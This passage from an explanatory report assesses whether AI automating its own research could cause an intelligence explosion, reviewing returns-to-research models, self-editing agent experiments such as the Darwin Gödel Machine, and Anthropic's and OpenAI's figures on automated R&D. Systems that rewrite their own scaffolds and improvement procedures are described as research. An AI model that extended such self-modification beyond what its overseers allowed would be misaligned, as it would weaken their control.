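Tadepalli's model instead concerns substitution between research tasks. In it, capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on the tasks it can do with a given amount of computing power. Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency.

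Efficiency is not enough by itself, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. In Thorstad's example, speeding up nine-tenths of the work makes the whole at most ten times faster. That limit assumes that extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another (σ = 0). With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. AI can raise this limit only by taking over more of the tasks.

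Greater capability alone is not enough either. If AI can do more tasks but does not become more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more kinds of work. The total supply of research labour stays the same, while new ideas become harder to find.

Each condition therefore has its own returns ratio, and both ratios must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of the first four estimates in the efficiency table, giving half the weight to the cost of running models. Dividing this average by the growth in research staff gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

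The ratio for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability indirectly from METR's time horizons.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR pays skilled people to do many of its tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. In its January 2026 data, the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023 onwards.

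Tadepalli uses the faster rate and attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs. To convert longer horizons into the share of research that AI can do, Tadepalli uses the spread of task lengths in METR's data to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

That 60% depends on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, the figure falls to about 30%, and the returns ratio for capability falls from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still above 1 but much closer to it.

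METR's tasks are also limited in length. The longest one with a measured human time took 18.5 hours. METR estimates that 31 of its tasks would take eight hours or more, but it has recorded people completing only five of them. Once a system can do most of the longest tasks, METR cannot tell whether the system's horizon is a day or a month. Research projects often take much longer than 18.5 hours, so Tadepalli has to assume that the pattern among tasks lasting hours continues among those lasting weeks or months.

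The tasks are also tidier than real research. They have a clear scope, require little knowledge of a particular project, and can be scored by a computer. A system could therefore have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and still struggle to decide which experiment is worth running.

### An explosion in half the simulations

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs.

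| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1, so an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

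Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure also depends on how the simulations combine the estimates of efficiency growth. Including the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues lowers the average, which reduces the efficiency ratio from about 1.26 to 1.07. But practically all the values the simulations draw are far above that estimate. The simulations therefore leave out the possibility that Gundlach and colleagues measured the right quantity, in which case there would be no explosion.

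The model's most serious omission is computing power for experiments. It includes only the computing power that runs artificial researchers, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even if both ratios were above 1. Tadepalli considers counting experimental computing as part of past research effort, which makes the estimated growth of that effort faster and lowers the efficiency ratio to about 0.8. But this still doesn't show what would happen if the supply of computing power stopped growing.

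Tadepalli also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so the model cannot describe fully automated research. It gives no special importance to AI that chooses research directions better than any person, though other forecasters expect such AI to drive an explosion. The data on staff numbers go back to late 2022, whereas the estimate of running costs starts in April 2024.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

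Cunningham and colleagues ask whether each improvement in AI now speeds up research enough to sustain acceleration. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. From past data, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and that efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of research effort. To sustain acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

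Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity has been about 9% per point of improvement in AI models. The best models from the AI company Anthropic gained 16 points between February 2025 and spring 2026. The estimate assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and it uses the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff later reported. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is probably too high, which would make the true gain even smaller. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

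This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because 9% is an average over the whole period. If the first eight points had raised productivity by a factor of 1.2 and the last eight by a factor of 3.3, the total would still be about fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have brought a gain of about 15%, which is the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, but they also cite one of tenfold. With the tenfold estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Research effort may have grown faster in the period the tenfold estimate covers, which would raise the threshold, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to check.

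### From human research to AI research

All these estimates assume that research by AI would bring returns similar to those of past research by people. This assumption gets some support from Thorstad's point that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

However, computing power grew rapidly during the same years as research staff, so nobody has observed what happens to modern AI research when staff multiply and computing power stays fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion. Some of the progress that these studies attribute to researchers may have come from the extra experiments that more computing power allowed, in which case r is lower than estimated.

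AI systems may also have different strengths from human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. An AI agent's first improvements cost much less, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This suggests that AI can have high returns at first and much lower ones afterwards, although the result comes from a single run on one task and later systems may do better.

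Uneven ability could cause the same pattern across a whole field. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would at most double. Measured returns would look excellent until there was almost no computing power left to save in that process.

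Better data could reduce some of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of AI companies' research budgets spent on running AI researchers. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams get and compare the teams' progress, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

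## Experiments on systems that improve themselves

Experiments can test the feedback loop directly, without relying on records of past human research, but most leave out the training of new models.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

Working systems rely on tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. Nearly all of them edit only the scaffold and leave the language model inside it unchanged.

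Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that prompts a language model for several improved versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the program on its own code. With GPT-4, the program's average score on a puzzle about noisy strings of bits rose over one to three rounds. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell. A version from the fourth round also beat the original on five unfamiliar tasks, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT problems, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. Four rounds are too few to show where the gains would end, but the method evidently needs a fairly capable model to work.

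In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop for 80 rounds. They began with a simple coding agent and kept an archive of every working version. In each round, the system picked a version from the archive, and that version studied the record of its own failures and edited its code to produce a new version. Useful edits let the agent replace single lines instead of whole files, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

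In the experiment's most informative comparison, the original agent did all the editing, so later agents could become better at coding but the editor never improved. Progress in that version soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Better editors therefore produced better edits, as the feedback premise requires.

Several groups have since changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to edit based on how well each agent's descendants have performed (see the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Group-Evolving Agents pools the records of two parent agents before each edit (see *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its failures across tasks and study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task.

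The table gives results on two programming tests. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages.

| System | Fixed model | Self-edits | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for editing, o3-mini for the test | 80 | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
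| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 93.2% |

These results contradict El Louadi's claim that such experiments level off after a cycle or two. After round 56 of its SWE-bench run, the Darwin system produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. Its designers stopped the run at 80 rounds, after about two weeks, and leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. The Mendel system's score on Polyglot is so close to 100% that the test can show little further improvement.

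Some of the differences are small. On SWE-bench, the Mendel system solved 47 of the 60 tasks and the Huxley system 44, a gap of about one standard error for a test of that length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent runs they could report.

Improvements to a scaffold often carry over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original Darwin agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved one solved 59.5%. Gains from scaffolds can therefore add to gains from better models. But the Darwin system deliberately started with a very simple agent, and catching up with known methods is probably easier than finding new ones. The resulting agent was about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed, but not as good as the best commercial ones.

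### Improving the ability to improve

The Darwin system could edit its agents but not the procedure that determined what they worked on. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. They kept the underlying models fixed and ran each method five times.

They first let the system improve itself at two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Then they froze the improvement procedure it had developed and gave it 50 rounds to produce better agents for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The best graders it produced reached a median accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0 for those produced by the original procedure, which was also frozen. Moving only the improvement procedure to the new task, without the agent that did the earlier tasks, gave almost all of the benefit.

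This is good evidence that a system can learn a general skill of improving programs. Among other things, the system had built itself a tool for tracking performance and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored 0 only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

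A longer test examined whether such gains compound. Both systems could now keep editing their improvement procedures for 200 rounds. The system with the transferred procedure had a head start, but it finished at 0.64 and the one that started from scratch finished at 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Hyperagents* therefore does not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement.

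### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has sped up the training of new models. It uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. DeepMind reported that this made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that would normally have taken engineers months. It also found a rule for scheduling jobs in data centres that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

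Gemini was therefore helping to make its successors cheaper to train. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said this loop took months to complete. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, they improve by 1% every three or four days. Halving the cost of training would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

Small savings can still matter if they add up. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past progress in algorithms to many incremental changes, and a smaller part to breakthroughs. To estimate the feedback from AlphaEvolve, outsiders would need to know how many such savings it finds in a year and how many savings engineers would have found without it. DeepMind's results do not include that comparison.

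### When models train on their own output

If AI is to improve without much new human data, models will have to learn partly from text that models wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost the rarer kinds of content and then deteriorated more generally, which researchers call model collapse.

Rare content disappears first because a model's output can omit it by chance. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of the original text, and each model writes 1,000 words for the next to learn from. The chance that the word never appears in the first model's output is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it. Errors in what remains also accumulate from one generation to the next.

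Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, regard model collapse as a further obstacle to self-improvement, separate from the limits of introspection. But collapse depends heavily on what happens to the old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can be avoided by adding each model's output to the existing data instead of replacing them. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. Keeping all the data multiplies the original error by only

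1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if each generation replaces the data and about 1.55 times if the data accumulate. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

Keeping real data prevents runaway decline but does not guarantee progress. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Filtering can help. Yunzhen Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained models on synthetic examples for calculating matrix eigenvalues and summarising news. Performance suffered when they used all the examples, but selecting the better ones prevented this, even when the selection was imperfect. Model collapse is therefore a danger of careless training rather than a general limit on self-improvement, though the problem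 of telling good output from bad remains.

### Producing answers and judging them

A model can learn from its own answers if it is better at recognising a good one than at producing one. Suppose it answers half of all questions correctly. It writes two independent answers to each question, and when exactly one is right, it picks that one with probability q. The proportion of correct answers it keeps is

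0.25 + 0.5 × q

A perfect judge raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, and one that is right 80% of the time raises it to 65%. A judge that guesses leaves accuracy at 50%, so training on the chosen answers teaches the model nothing new.

In early tests, models were poor judges of their own reasoning. Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and correct its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. Yuda Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had selected themselves, and the gains usually ran out within two or three rounds. Larger models gained more from judging their answers, but their gains ran out just as quickly.

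These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date. The underlying limit is more durable, because a model that gets no outside information can only draw out what it already knows, though doing so may still be very useful. The limit does not apply when something other than the model checks the answers, such as a proof checker, software tests or a laboratory experiment. All the self-editing systems above rely on such outside tests.

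Much research has no such test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to address this by improving the judges along with the agents they score. It reports gains in writing papers and proofs, which a fixed test cannot score directly. It also reports better results than a version of the Huxley system on two coding tests. The coding results are easier to trust because the judges can be checked against the right answers.

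### Agents that do AI research

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. At a workshop in 2025, one of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) considers peer review too unreliable to show how well AI can do research. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

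Kirgis and colleagues instead took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running Opus 4.8, and further credit for experiments.

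The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the agents would fail had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The two papers were still poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those in the original papers, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The original papers had taken months, but lack of time or money doesn't seem to explain the agents' failure, since both left more than half of their budget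 for the model unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The AI reviewers' rejections suggest that models may judge research better than they produce it, in which case they could learn from those judgments. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts as a good one.

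In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got a much better result from the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem and shared their findings. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. The search ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped rising.

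For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who contributed ideas for seven of the problems and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

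The comparison favours the agents because they could try an idea, see its score and revise it, whereas the researchers had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would typically be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. The low cost is easier to establish. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher earned $150.

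The two studies used the same model and got opposite results, so the difference between their tasks probably explains much of the difference in results. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to raise and could test an idea within an hour, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. How much AI can speed up its own development therefore depends partly on how much of that development consists of raising a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how large that share is.

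Chen and colleagues also tried their method on a much larger system. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released version on the same ten behaviours. One AI model therefore did part of the work of finishing another, but only on problems that people had already defined and learned to measure.

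### Developers working with AI

Most AI research still involves people, so the effect of AI on their speed matters too. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

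The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the mistaken belief is still relevant because Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the current feedback relies on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff self-reported. People may judge a fourfold gain more accurately than a small one, but the trial is a good reason to measure it.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results the following February. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and did not submit the tasks where they expected it to help most. This probably made the measured benefit too small. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to recruit people who will agree to work without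 it.

### The missing experiment

No public experiment has yet varied computing power and research labour separately over several generations of models. The self-editing programs revise themselves over many rounds, but the underlying model stays fixed. Chen and colleagues' research agents train models, but those models are not then used as research agents.

A suitable experiment would have four groups: one with a baseline amount of AI labour and computing power, one with four times the labour, one with four times the computing power, and one with four times both. In each group, the model produced in one round would do the research for the next. A fifth group would keep the original model as the researcher throughout, like the comparison in the Darwin experiment. Researchers would record how much the model improved in each round and how long the round took.

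The group given only extra labour would help to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree. If labour and computing power have equal weight, quadrupling labour multiplies research effort by 2.25 when σ is 2 and by 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Telling these cases apart would probably take many repeated runs.

The main difficulty is that models cheap enough to train repeatedly may be too weak to do research, as GPT-3.5 was too weak to improve its own scaffold. Models strong enough to do research cost far more to train, and few organisations could afford several generations of them in four or five parallel groups. A strong model could do research on small ones, which would show how well labour replaces computing power, but the small models would never take over the research, so their improvements would not feed back into it.

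## What AI companies report about AI doing their research

AI companies have several generations of large models and use AI agents to help build each one, so they can observe the feedback loop that outside experimenters cannot afford to reproduce. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. The figures come from ordinary work with no comparison group, and the companies collected nearly all of them themselves.

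### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most widely quoted figure. By May, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The software Anthropic used to count the lines of code misses some of Claude's work, so the true share may be higher.

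In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Staff also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years of work if nobody would otherwise have made them.

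In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues used this fourfold gain to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR found evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

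### Tests of speed and judgement

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic warns against assuming that the 52-fold gain would carry over to full-scale training, where it would cut computing time by 98%. By comparison, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The test is better evidence of how much models have improved at a fixed task with a clear score.

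Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to each detour and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the best model's idea in 51% of comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

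Those moments favour the model, because Anthropic picked them knowing that the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that models' judgement is improving, but it does not show that their judgement is better than researchers'.

Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

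### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI, which divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI had automated it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 5, nobody needs to be involved, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found no work at that level.

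Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. The share at level 4 was below 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all the increase came within about five months. In August, roughly 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

A share like this can grow without any human project going faster. If people lead 100 projects and Claude leads another 35 that nobody had time for, Claude leads 26% of the total, but the first 100 take as long as before. How much the extra projects speed up progress, if at all, depends on how valuable they are.

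### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that it had done so. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined the term and measured the result itself.

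By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices customers pay. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Three agents that pursue the same bad idea for eight hours add 24 hours to the total.

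Agents still needed help. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is higher than OpenAI's rate, but the two are not comparable. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no correction, while OpenAI also counts tasks where people stepped in. The tasks also differed, and both companies used an AI system to grade them.

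OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, newer models did not complete a noticeably larger share of the tasks researchers gave them, even though they did much better on standard tests.

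Agents could also have improved without their success rate rising. OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, and researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length. Agents would also complete three times as many tasks at the same success rate if researchers gave them three times as many. Naam's reading is good evidence against a sudden leap in reliability, but much weaker evidence that agents contributed no more in July than in January.

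### Is progress itself speeding up?

The companies make more modest claims about the pace of progress, which is what the feedback premise is about. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

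The Epoch Capabilities Index is an outside measure of AI capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared on one scale if a third model was tested on both of their benchmarks. The method requires no assumption about how fast ability grows, so it can detect an acceleration.

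Epoch found that the best score began rising faster around April 2024, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, about 16 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of progress across the industry during that year, the rise should have been nearer 30 points, assuming a point represents the same amount of progress at every level.

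*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview represented about half a year of normal progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Outside estimates put the same model on trend on Epoch's version. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's version includes more tests of coding and autonomous agents, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end. He gives more weight to Anthropic's because coding and autonomous work matter more for starting a feedback loop.

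That is a sensible reason to watch Anthropic's index, but the index does not measure what causes a jump. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, the company credited the jump to human research rather than to help from AI. One model is also not enough to establish a new trend.

The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside evaluator that examined Anthropic between August and October 2026 using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The website Globaia summarises the result as a rough doubling of the pace of progress in improving models on well-specified tasks. This is the strongest sign of acceleration so far, but it concerns only one company and the kind of task at which AI improves most easily. More staff and computing power could also explain part of the faster pace.

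### How all the figures can be true

Engineers can write eight times as much code while research goes less than twice as fast, because writing code is only part of research. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If 80% of a 100-day project becomes ten times faster and the rest is unchanged, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole |
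|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 80% | unlimited | 5 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |

The first row could describe Anthropic. If coding used to take 40% of research time (an invented figure) and is now eight times faster, research as a whole is only 1.5 times faster. Coding would have to have taken at least 57% of the time for that speedup alone to double the pace of research.

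In the second row, the unchanged fifth of the work now takes 20 of the 28 days, or 71% of the time. Anthropic already has a bottleneck of this kind, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. It now has Claude review code too, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Computing power is another bottleneck. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's hacking ability. The following week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but a rise in experiments with other models made up for about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. When experiments are already waiting for chips, agents that propose more mostly lengthen the queue, although better agents could help by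 choosing which to run first.

Even a real speed-up of the whole research process would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company's models improve by 14 index points a year and AI makes its research 1.5 times faster. Its models then improve by 21 points a year, and the rate stays at 21 unless the better models speed up research again. A rise from 1% to 26% on an automation index shows a change in how people work, but does not by itself show whether each speed-up leads to another.

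Research also takes time to reach released models. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so much of the work behind the models released that September took place when AI was contributing far less than it was by August. The index's steady trend up to September is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the automation that Anthropic measured in August. If that automation matters as much as Anthropic's figures suggest, models released in 2027 should rise above the trend.

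### Incentives and audits

Both companies benefit from appearing to lead the race to automate research. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June figures while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. But a company also has reasons to report a small effect. Anthropic uses its risk reports to assess whether automated research makes its models dangerous, and evidence of rapid acceleration would make it harder to defend a reassuring conclusion. The fourfold gain appeared in an essay about how fast AI is advancing, and the statement that research was not yet twice as fast appeared in a risk report. Both can be true, since individual output and the pace of progress are different things, but the two documents were written for different purposes.

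METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the section's conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so its findings do not extend to Mythos Preview or later systems.

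Outsiders cannot repeat most of the companies' measurements, because the work records, the code and sometimes the models are private. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports. To test the feedback premise, evaluators would need several things that a public summary leaves out:

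- a random sample of the work behind each automation rating, which people could grade without seeing the model's rating
- monthly figures for research staff, for the computing power spent on experiments and for the computing power spent on running agents
- the computing power needed to reach a fixed score with each new training method, including methods that failed or that the company never released
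- the generation time of each new model

The second and third items would let evaluators estimate how much of any acceleration came from AI rather than from more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised comparison of research teams, which would give a clearer answer. Evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings without the company's approval, because a company that can choose which results to release can make either a fast or a slow loop look convincing.

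## Tests of what greater ability achieves

Faster AI research matters to the rest of the world only if more capable systems can achieve much more than people can. Testing this assumption, the power premise, requires settings where researchers can measure both ability and results. Games allow the clearest measurements, but forecasting, persuasion and software development are closer to the kinds of power people worry about.

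### What perfect play can achieve

Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the same is true of checkers, after running computers on the problem on and off for 18 years. In such games, extra intelligence would not help one perfect player beat another.

The advantage of greater skill depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes. Marion Tinsley, a checkers world champion, lost only a handful of games in four decades, so a perfect program would have drawn most of its games with him. The same program would beat a casual player nearly every time.

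*Superintelligence is not omniscience* gives two reasons why a task might leave little room to improve on human performance. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Chess fits neither case, since the best programs are far stronger than any person and may still fall short of perfect play.

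### Chess without a rook or a queen

A handicap can show how many resources a given advantage in skill is worth. In a game such as chess, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. If the two sides then score equally, the advantage in skill is worth as much as the missing piece.

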